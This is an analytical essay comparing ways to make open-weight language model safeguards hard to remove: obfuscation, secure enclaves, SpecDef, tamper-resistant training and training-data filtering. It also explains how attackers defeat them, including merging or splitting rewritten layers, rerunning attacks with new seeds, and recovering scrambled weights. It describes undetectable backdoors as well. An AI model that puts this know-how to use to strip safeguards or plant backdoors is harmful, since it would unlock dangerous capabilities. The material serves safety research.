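Hazardous knowledge probably includes both kinds, but most of it seems closer to arithmetic. A language model acquires much of its ability to help with a weapon by generalising from chemistry, engineering and laboratory practice, which it also needs for permitted answers. An attacker could split a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless, or fill the gaps from a textbook. A detail found by trial and error and never published is more like a pseudorandom value, and so is each of the invented biographies that El Feghali and colleagues used to test their lock. But a developer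 who can list such details in advance could try to keep them out of the training data instead.

K may also not exist. The size requirement is fairly mild because the developer can pad P before obfuscating it, but padding has limits. A table of all permitted answers would contain no forbidden ones, but even for ten-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would need about 10⁴⁷ entries, which is too many to pad P to match.

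The requirement of identical behaviour is much harder to meet. A model trained on filtered data would give slightly different word probabilities from M on nearly every prompt, so the guarantee of iO wouldn't apply. K also has to match M on questions that H permits but that closely resemble forbidden ones. If M answers an emergency doctor's questions well because it contains detailed knowledge of poisons, K has to answer them equally well, and an attacker might be able to work out the forbidden answers from K.

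The proof in *OML* that iO can protect a permit check does not address this problem. It compares the plain program with a second program that behaves the same way but has the check built into the model's computation. Since the obfuscated versions look alike, a method that removes the check from one should also remove it from the other. This is a contradiction, as the proof needs, only if nobody can remove the check from the second program, which the proof assumes. The program in *OML* must also give full answers to anyone with a permit, so every program with the same behaviour must be able to produce those answers.

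### Obfuscating a neural network

Most iO schemes work on Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, show how to apply iO to a neural network in three steps:

1. Convert the network into a Boolean circuit.
2. Obfuscate the circuit.
3. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network.

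The circuit only approximates the original network, because it works with bits and has to round the network's numbers. This needn't weaken the argument about K, since a developer would add the safety check after the rounding, and the comparison would be between two circuits.

The guarantee also holds against the key-recovery attacks that break ReLU ciphers by feeding a network numbers between 0 and 1. Step 3 is a public procedure that anyone could apply to the obfuscated circuit, so the final network can't reveal more than the circuit does.

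Kalavasis and colleagues used the method to prove that if iO and one-way functions exist, someone can give any trained network a backdoor with two properties: no efficient test can find it, even with the full weights, and seeing it used doesn't help anyone else use it. The 2022 constructions of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had the first property only for special networks with random features, and lacked the second.

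The proof depends on an assumption that Kalavasis and colleagues call the honest obfuscated pipeline: honest developers also obfuscate their models before release, for example to protect trade secrets or private training data. A tester then has to tell an obfuscated model with a backdoor from an obfuscated model without one. If honest developers published ordinary weights, as they do today, an obfuscated model would stand out. A safeguard doesn't need this assumption, because the developer has no reason to hide that the model is obfuscated.

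One part of their method would also let a developer give approved laboratories a way past the refusal. The program would contain a 256-bit number and lift the refusal for anyone who supplies a 128-bit key that a public function turns into that number. Without the key, the number looks random. If it really were random, there would almost certainly be no matching key, because the 128-bit keys can produce at most one in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of the possible numbers. The refusal would then never lift, and the program would behave exactly like P. So to anyone without the key, the obfuscated program looks just like one that has no working key, and adding the key doesn't help them. As with encrypted modules, the protection ends if a laboratory leaks the key.

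But the backdoor result is bad for users, because if the public accepts obfuscated models for their safeguards, nobody outside the developer can check what else the models contain.

### The price of an obfuscated model

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. They cite a 2021 scheme that builds indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) from natural cryptographic assumptions, which gives good reason to think iO is possible. But a scheme can be efficient in theory and still be far too slow to use.

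Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, write that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) "remains far from practical". In recent schemes, anyone who runs the obfuscated program has to repeat a slow encryption step for every bit of the input. Diamond iO replaces this repeated encryption with simple matrix products. PSE, a research group linked to the Ethereum Foundation, still listed obfuscation at 64 bits or more as a goal in the 2026 roadmap on its *Machina iO* page. The roadmap was 10% complete in May 2026.

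By comparison, a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16,000 bits, or 250 times as many. The program would also be enormous. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 7 billion multiplications for every token, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes hundreds of gates. The circuit for a single token would therefore have trillions of gates before obfuscation made it larger.

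Goldwasser and Rothblum suggest that obfuscating a small core of the program may be enough for some applications. That would greatly reduce the overhead, but it's hard to see how it would work for a refusal. If the developer obfuscated only H, the attacker could ignore its output and use the rest of the model. If the core computed something the rest of the model depends on, the attacker could record its inputs and outputs and train a replacement on them.

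Even if obfuscation took no extra computation, users couldn't fine-tune the model on their own data, and researchers couldn't study how it works. They could still train a new model on its answers, but so could an attacker. *OML* estimates that learning a model to within an error of ε takes a number of answers roughly proportional to d/ε², where d measures the model's complexity, so halving the error takes four times as many. An owner who issues a permit for each answer can limit the number, but O(P) responds to any number of permitted requests. An attacker could therefore train a copy that has the permitted abilities, then try to teach it the forbidden ones.

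Finally, H itself has to be right, because obfuscation preserves its mistakes. If H misses one rewording in 10,000, a script that tries 46,000 independent rewordings has a 99% chance of getting a harmful request through. The provider of a hosted model might notice the attempts and block the account, but a downloaded program can't stop someone from restarting it. The developer also can't repair H in copies that people already have. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that no general method can guarantee a filter that is much weaker than the model and still catches every harmful request.

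### Cheaper substitutes

*OML* compares several ways to get some of the benefits of obfuscation with existing technology.

| Approach | What the protection relies on | Extra computation | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software obfuscation | Attackers failing to understand the code | Negligible | Before the answer |
| Secure hardware | The chip and its maker | Moderate | Before the answer |
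| Homomorphic encryption | Mathematics | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times as much | Before the answer |
| Fingerprints with financial penalties | Fear of losing a deposit | Low | After a violation |

Ordinary software obfuscation renames parts of the program, adds fake branches and mixes the check into the model's calculations. *OML* concedes that skilled attackers will eventually undo it. With homomorphic encryption, only the owner can decrypt the answers, so the owner has to take part every time someone uses the model. Users therefore lose much of the independence they would gain by downloading a model.

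*OML* presents the last version in the table as ready to use. Companies that host a model leave a deposit and must report every use, and inspectors check their reporting by sending secret fingerprint prompts. If a company leaves 10% of its queries unreported, 50 independent prompts have a 99.5% chance of catching it. This could work for collecting fees. But *OML* itself says that preventing harmful output requires enforcement before the model answers, and inspectors would not check someone who misuses a model in private.

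Secure hardware is the most practical substitute for an obfuscated safety check. An enclave is an isolated part of a processor that runs code and holds data that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only the enclave can decrypt them, and put H inside it too. But most enclaves are too slow and have too little memory to run a whole language model, so designers scramble the weights and let an ordinary graphics processor do the heavy matrix multiplications, while the enclave does the lighter steps and unscrambles the results.

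Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, analysed how well this hides the weights. Write W for a matrix of weights and X for the numbers that enter that layer. The simplest method adds a matrix R of random numbers. The graphics processor receives W + R and computes X(W + R), and the enclave recovers the correct result by subtracting:

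X(W + R) − XR = XW.

This hides W well but defeats the purpose, because computing XR takes the enclave as much work as computing XW would have. Earlier designs therefore used scrambling that is cheaper to undo:

- changing only a few of the weights;
- adding a low-rank matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices;
- shuffling the columns of W;
- multiplying each column by a secret number.

Undoing a rank-16 mask on a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs takes about 131,000 multiplications per token, compared with 16.8 million for a fully random mask.

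Zhou and colleagues found that the methods that need little computation, even when combined, preserve much of the information in the directions of the weight columns. Each column is a list of numbers that defines a direction in space. Shuffling or scaling the columns doesn't change their directions. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) point the same way. Altering a few weights barely changes the directions, and a low-rank mask affects only a small part of the space.

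In this setting, a company has fine-tuned a public model and wants to keep the result secret. The attacker knows the public model, and its columns point in similar directions to those of the secret model, so the attacker can match the scrambled columns to the public ones. The attacker then combines several scrambled versions to remove the masks, and repairs what is left by fine-tuning on at most 1% of the original amount of task data. This produced close copies of models protected by earlier defences, including three defences published at leading conferences.

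They also propose two new kinds of scrambling, which mix the columns with one another and also disturb the rows. On four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the new scheme reduced the average accuracy of the attacker's copy to what someone could achieve without seeing any weights. However, they tested it only against their existing attack, which they didn't adapt to the new scheme, and they don't claim that it is secure in general.

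This attack uses a related published model as a reference, so the results may overstate the danger to a completely new model whose developer has never published a related one. They also understate the danger in another respect, because Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who follows the protocol and only watches. Someone who wants harmful answers could also make the graphics processor return altered results, for example to weaken the model's internal signal for refusal. The enclave would need to check the results, which it can do with random tests that take little computation.

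The enclave provably recovers the correct product XW, and a fully random mask with large enough numbers provably reveals very little about W. For masks that need less computation, the evidence that W stays hidden is that attempted attacks failed. Keeping the mask secret and preventing anyone from skipping H depend entirely on the hardware. Zhou and colleagues leave out attacks on the hardware, such as those that infer secrets from timing or power use. These attacks matter more for an open release than for a data centre, because in an open release the attacker owns the machine and can work on it for as long as they like.

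Some newer NVIDIA graphics processors have their own protected mode, which Zhou and colleagues also leave out. A developer could use it to run the whole model in protected hardware, instead of running scrambled weights on an ordinary processor. The safeguard would then depend entirely on the chip, and people without an approved chip couldn't run the model.

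## How do safeguards built to survive fine-tuning compare?

SpecDef, the weight-rewriting algorithm from Rosati and colleagues, changes a network's form but keeps its behaviour, as an obfuscator does. But it makes the weights hard to train while leaving them readable.

### Same outputs, harder training

For example, suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and multiplies its input x by v and then by u, so its output is uvx. If u = v = 1, the output equals the input. If the weights are changed to u = 1,000 and v = 0.001, their product is still 1, so the outputs stay the same.

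Suppose an attacker wants to train the model to multiply by some other number t. For the input x = 1, the loss is ½(uv − t)². Its gradient has two parts, (uv − t)v for the weight u and (uv − t)u for the weight v. When the error uv − t is small, one training step with learning rate η multiplies it by approximately

1 − η(u² + v²).

The error shrinks only if η is less than 2/(u² + v²). For a target close to 1, that limit is about 1 with the original weights and about 0.000002 with the rewritten ones. Above the limit, each step overshoots by more than the one before.

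The rewrite doesn't protect the two-weight model, because the attacker can use the lower learning rate and reach t just as quickly. But in a large network, the other weights still have ordinary slopes and barely move at such a low rate. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn at all below a rate of about 10⁻⁶, so a strong enough rewrite leaves the attacker no rate that works.

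In a real network, u and v are matrices. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest few singular values of a layer by a number α, then inserts another layer that divides by α in the same directions.

A developer could in theory slow training in two other ways, by placing the model in a region where gradient descent gets stuck or by moving it far from any harmful model. Rosati and colleagues argue that neither is promising. Such regions are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and noisy training can escape them. Moving the model far away is difficult because a pretrained model starts close to most fine-tuning goals.

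The main test of SpecDef used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had gone through unlearning, which is training that suppresses a model's knowledge of a subject. WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that serves as a stand-in for weapons expertise, measured how much of that knowledge the model showed. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 20% to over 60% in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef applied to five layers at α = 10,000, every run at every learning rate broke down, after an average of 10 to 13 steps. By then the model's perplexity had doubled, and accuracy was still around 20%.

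Even with α at one billion, scores on four general capability benchmarks changed by at most one point. But a weak rewrite can make relearning faster. With the Muon optimiser at one learning rate, α = 1,000 reduced the average time to relearn the biology from 316 steps to 140.

### How an informed attacker undoes the rewrite

In the two-weight model, the attacker can multiply the two weights, 1,000 and 0.001, and train their product. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that this also works on SpecDef, since anyone who recognises a rewritten layer and its compensating partner can merge them. If the developer has rewritten only a few layers, an attacker could probably also freeze those pairs of layers and train the rest of the network, because the gradients elsewhere depend only on each pair's product.

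They didn't try to disguise the pairs because they also prove that a more general attack works. An attacker can replace a layer that stretches by a factor M with k layers that each stretch by the k-th root of M. For example, three layers that each stretch by 100 can replace one that stretches by 1,000,000, and none of them is steep enough to ruin training. In a test with one rewritten layer, one added layer was enough to undo α = 100,000, and three were enough for α = 1,000,000,000. Increasing α takes the developer no extra effort, but it adds very little work for the attacker.

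The attack takes more computation when the developer has rewritten every layer. SpecDef roughly doubled the size of a 360-million-parameter model, and undoing it made the model another 4 times larger for α = 100,000 and 10 times larger for α = 10,000,000. At the higher setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which an ordinary gaming graphics card can handle.

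Rosati and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about network components, that only changes to the weight matrices can make curvature arbitrarily steep, so the same attack applies to every method of this type. They suggest looking at hardware checks and functional encryption for security against a determined attacker. Functional encryption lets a key holder learn one chosen result from encrypted data and nothing else.

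### Training against simulated attackers

Other methods train the model to resist fine-tuning. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed this in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). During training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the starting weights so that the attack works poorly but the model remains useful for its intended tasks. They aimed to increase the computing, data and skill that a harmful adaptation needs, as a supplement to access controls.

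Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a version of this idea to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their method, TAR, works as follows:

1. Suppress the dangerous knowledge by an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Simulate attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps each.
3. Change the original weights so that the attacked model is as uncertain as possible about dangerous subjects.
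4. In the same update, keep the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 750 rounds.

It matters that step 3 aims to make the attacked model as uncertain as possible. The earlier approach aimed to make it as wrong as possible, and the resulting model resisted only the first few steps of an attack.

In the TAR paper's tests, the undefended model scored 70.5% on WMDP-Bio. The TAR model scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks. The best of the four comparison methods in the main results rose to 61.3%. But TAR also reduced accuracy on the other MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, this loss averaged 10.6 points.

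TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, standard prompts for drawing out harmful answers worked 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the attacks with the official code and the released model. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. In the original results, two of the three attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the reruns, all three exceeded 60% at least once. An attacker can therefore break the defence by repeating an attack that failed the first time.

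Qi and colleagues also worked out why TAR had seemed to resist attacks. In the first few steps of an attack, its gradients become enormous and throw the weights off course, much like what SpecDef is designed to do. They raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30 and lowered it towards the end. This removed the early spike, and the attack succeeded consistently. Training on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also restored most of the lost accuracy.

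Tests on a wider set of benchmarks also showed more damage. The model's score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a coding test. The model often wrote nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied with more harmful requests than before, perhaps because the new training had eroded its refusals.

The preprint of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the published abstract claims hundreds. Rosati and colleagues later found that whether TAR, the paper's method, withstands even hundreds of steps depends on the learning rate. At 10⁻⁶, TAR still held after 510 steps, but at 10⁻⁵, 66 steps were enough to pass 60%.

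Attackers don't always need fine-tuning to get past these defenses. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that well-known attacks involving no fine-tuning raised success rates against defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Leaving the knowledge out

SpecDef and TAR both start with a finished model, whereas *Deep Ignorance*, a project led by EleutherAI, kept hazardous biology out of the training text. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained two or more blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A less strict version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed 4.96% of all documents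 in that stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the total training computation, but a developer can use it only by training a model from scratch.

The filtered models showed no apparent loss on general benchmarks, including 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects. EleutherAI attacked them by fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology. They resisted for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit-breaking but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. Adding documents with deliberately false biology to the final stage didn't help.

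The retest by Rosati and colleagues gave less favourable results. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the most heavily filtered model reached only 47.6% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps, but at 3 × 10⁻⁵ it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps. EleutherAI used a rate between these two. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the full test, so it removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Such shortcuts could account for much of a 60% score on the full test.

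A simpler way around filtering is to put the missing facts in the prompt. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a paper abstract containing each answer. Circuit-breaking blocked this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. EleutherAI points out that a person who can find the right abstract may not need the model much. That is a fair point about single facts, but it is weaker for a plan that combines many papers.

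Even the 305-million-token attack used only about 0.06% as much text as the model's original training did. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 at current prices if the attacker already has suitable text.

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own test on models that predict protein sequences, which developers usually release openly. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. At the largest size, removing viral proteins reduced the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in those proteins by 0.124 and left predictions for other proteins almost unaffected. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences reversed this loss. Restoring the model's ability to fill in hidden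 parts of viral sequences cost the most, at $47 to $79, while restoring the mutation predictions took about a third as much computation. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, even the more expensive step took less than half a percent of the computation used to train the model. Fine-tuning did slightly worsen performance on other proteins, at least in the 650-million-parameter model, for which they report the figures.

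### Pushing the knowledge away

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they ran one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of an ordinary training step, so it makes the model worse at predicting those documents.

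They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needs to bring the model to the level of an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion parameters, the averages were:

- 100,000 tokens after filtering alone;
- 150,000 after filtering followed by unlearning;
- 230,000 after token-level filtering, which hides individual medical words and keeps the rest of the document;
- 2.09 million after filtering with suppression.

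The advantage over filtering alone grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Compared with the unfiltered model, loss was 0.01 higher on general text and 0.59 higher on biology questions. Filtering alone raised loss on biology questions by 0.44, and token-level filtering raised it by 1.01.

The relative improvement is large, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, at 20 training tokens per parameter. In a longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered model, but by then it was no better protected than the model with token-level filtering.

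The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi found that undoing plain filtering took slightly fewer tokens as models grew ninefold, but in the protein models it took more tokens as size increased. The two studies used different kinds of data, and Glarou and Jaggi also trained larger models on more text, so neither trend is a reliable guide to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

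### The methods side by side

The table compares these methods with the main constructions from earlier sections. The attacks were very different, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Method | Capability cost | Computing cost | Attack survived | What removes it | Attacker's assumed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDef | At most 1 point on four benchmarks | Seconds, plus extra layers | All learning rates tested, with a strong rewrite | Merging the paired layers | Weights, but not the method |
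| TAR | 7.5 to 12.6 points on MMLU, and most maths ability | 750 rounds of simulated attacks | Up to 5,000 steps in its developers' tests | A new random seed or a slower start | Weights and text on the subject |
| *Deep Ignorance* | None apparent outside biology | Under 1% of training, before release | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | Facts in the prompt, or a higher learning rate in one retest | Weights and text on the subject |
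| *DETER* | Small in general, larger in biology | One extra step in every 50 | Just under 2.09 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens of medical text | Weights and text on the subject |
| Signature check | None | A small extra circuit | Any amount of plain gradient descent | Deleting the check or replacing its public key | Training data, but not the signing key |
| Fingerprints | Usually small | Minutes for a few prompts | Tens of thousands of ordinary examples | Output filters or targeted erasure | Weights, but not the secret prompts |
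| Obfuscated safety check | None in theory | Far too high to run | Any efficient attack, if nobody can work out the missing answers | Learning those answers elsewhere | Everything except the obfuscator's random choices |

The methods that take little compute and reduce capability almost not at all mostly rely on the attacker overlooking something in the model file. Filtering the training data is the exception, because even an attacker who knows exactly how EleutherAI chose its documents has no layer to merge or circuit to delete. Pruning or rewriting the weights wouldn't bring back facts the model never learned, so the attacker has to supply them.

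### Does filtering refute the entanglement argument?

It might seem to, since a filtered model fails at some harmful tasks, keeps its unrelated abilities and resists fine-tuning longer than most alternatives.

But the argument is about guarding an ability that the model has. Its first step depends on someone being able to remove the safeguard and leave a working, more dangerous model. A filtered model ideally has nothing to remove, because it never had the dangerous ability. An attacker has to add that ability, and the difficulty depends on how hard the subject is to learn for a model already trained on related subjects. The program K in the obfuscation argument was safe for the same reason, since it contained no forbidden answers.

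This limits how much protection filtering can give. A model that reads English and understands general biology can learn one more branch of biology cheaply, judging by the $50 and $80 figures, so filtering is far from unremovable. The developer can raise that limit by also removing neighbouring subjects, but legitimate users then lose more.

This looks like the trade-off in the entanglement argument, though it arises differently. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter models, moving from document filtering to token-level filtering roughly doubled both the attacker's work and the damage to the models' biology capability. Suppression, however, was nine times as resistant as token-level filtering and did less damage to biology. So a safeguard can be more resistant without reducing capability more, at least when the attacker's budget is a few million tokens.

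Filtering also works only against harms that depend on specialised knowledge. Writing a convincing fraudulent email takes the same skills as writing a convincing honest one, and the fraudster can put the victim's details in the prompt. No developer could filter out those skills and still have a useful language model, so a safeguard against such misuse has to restrict how people use an ability the model keeps.
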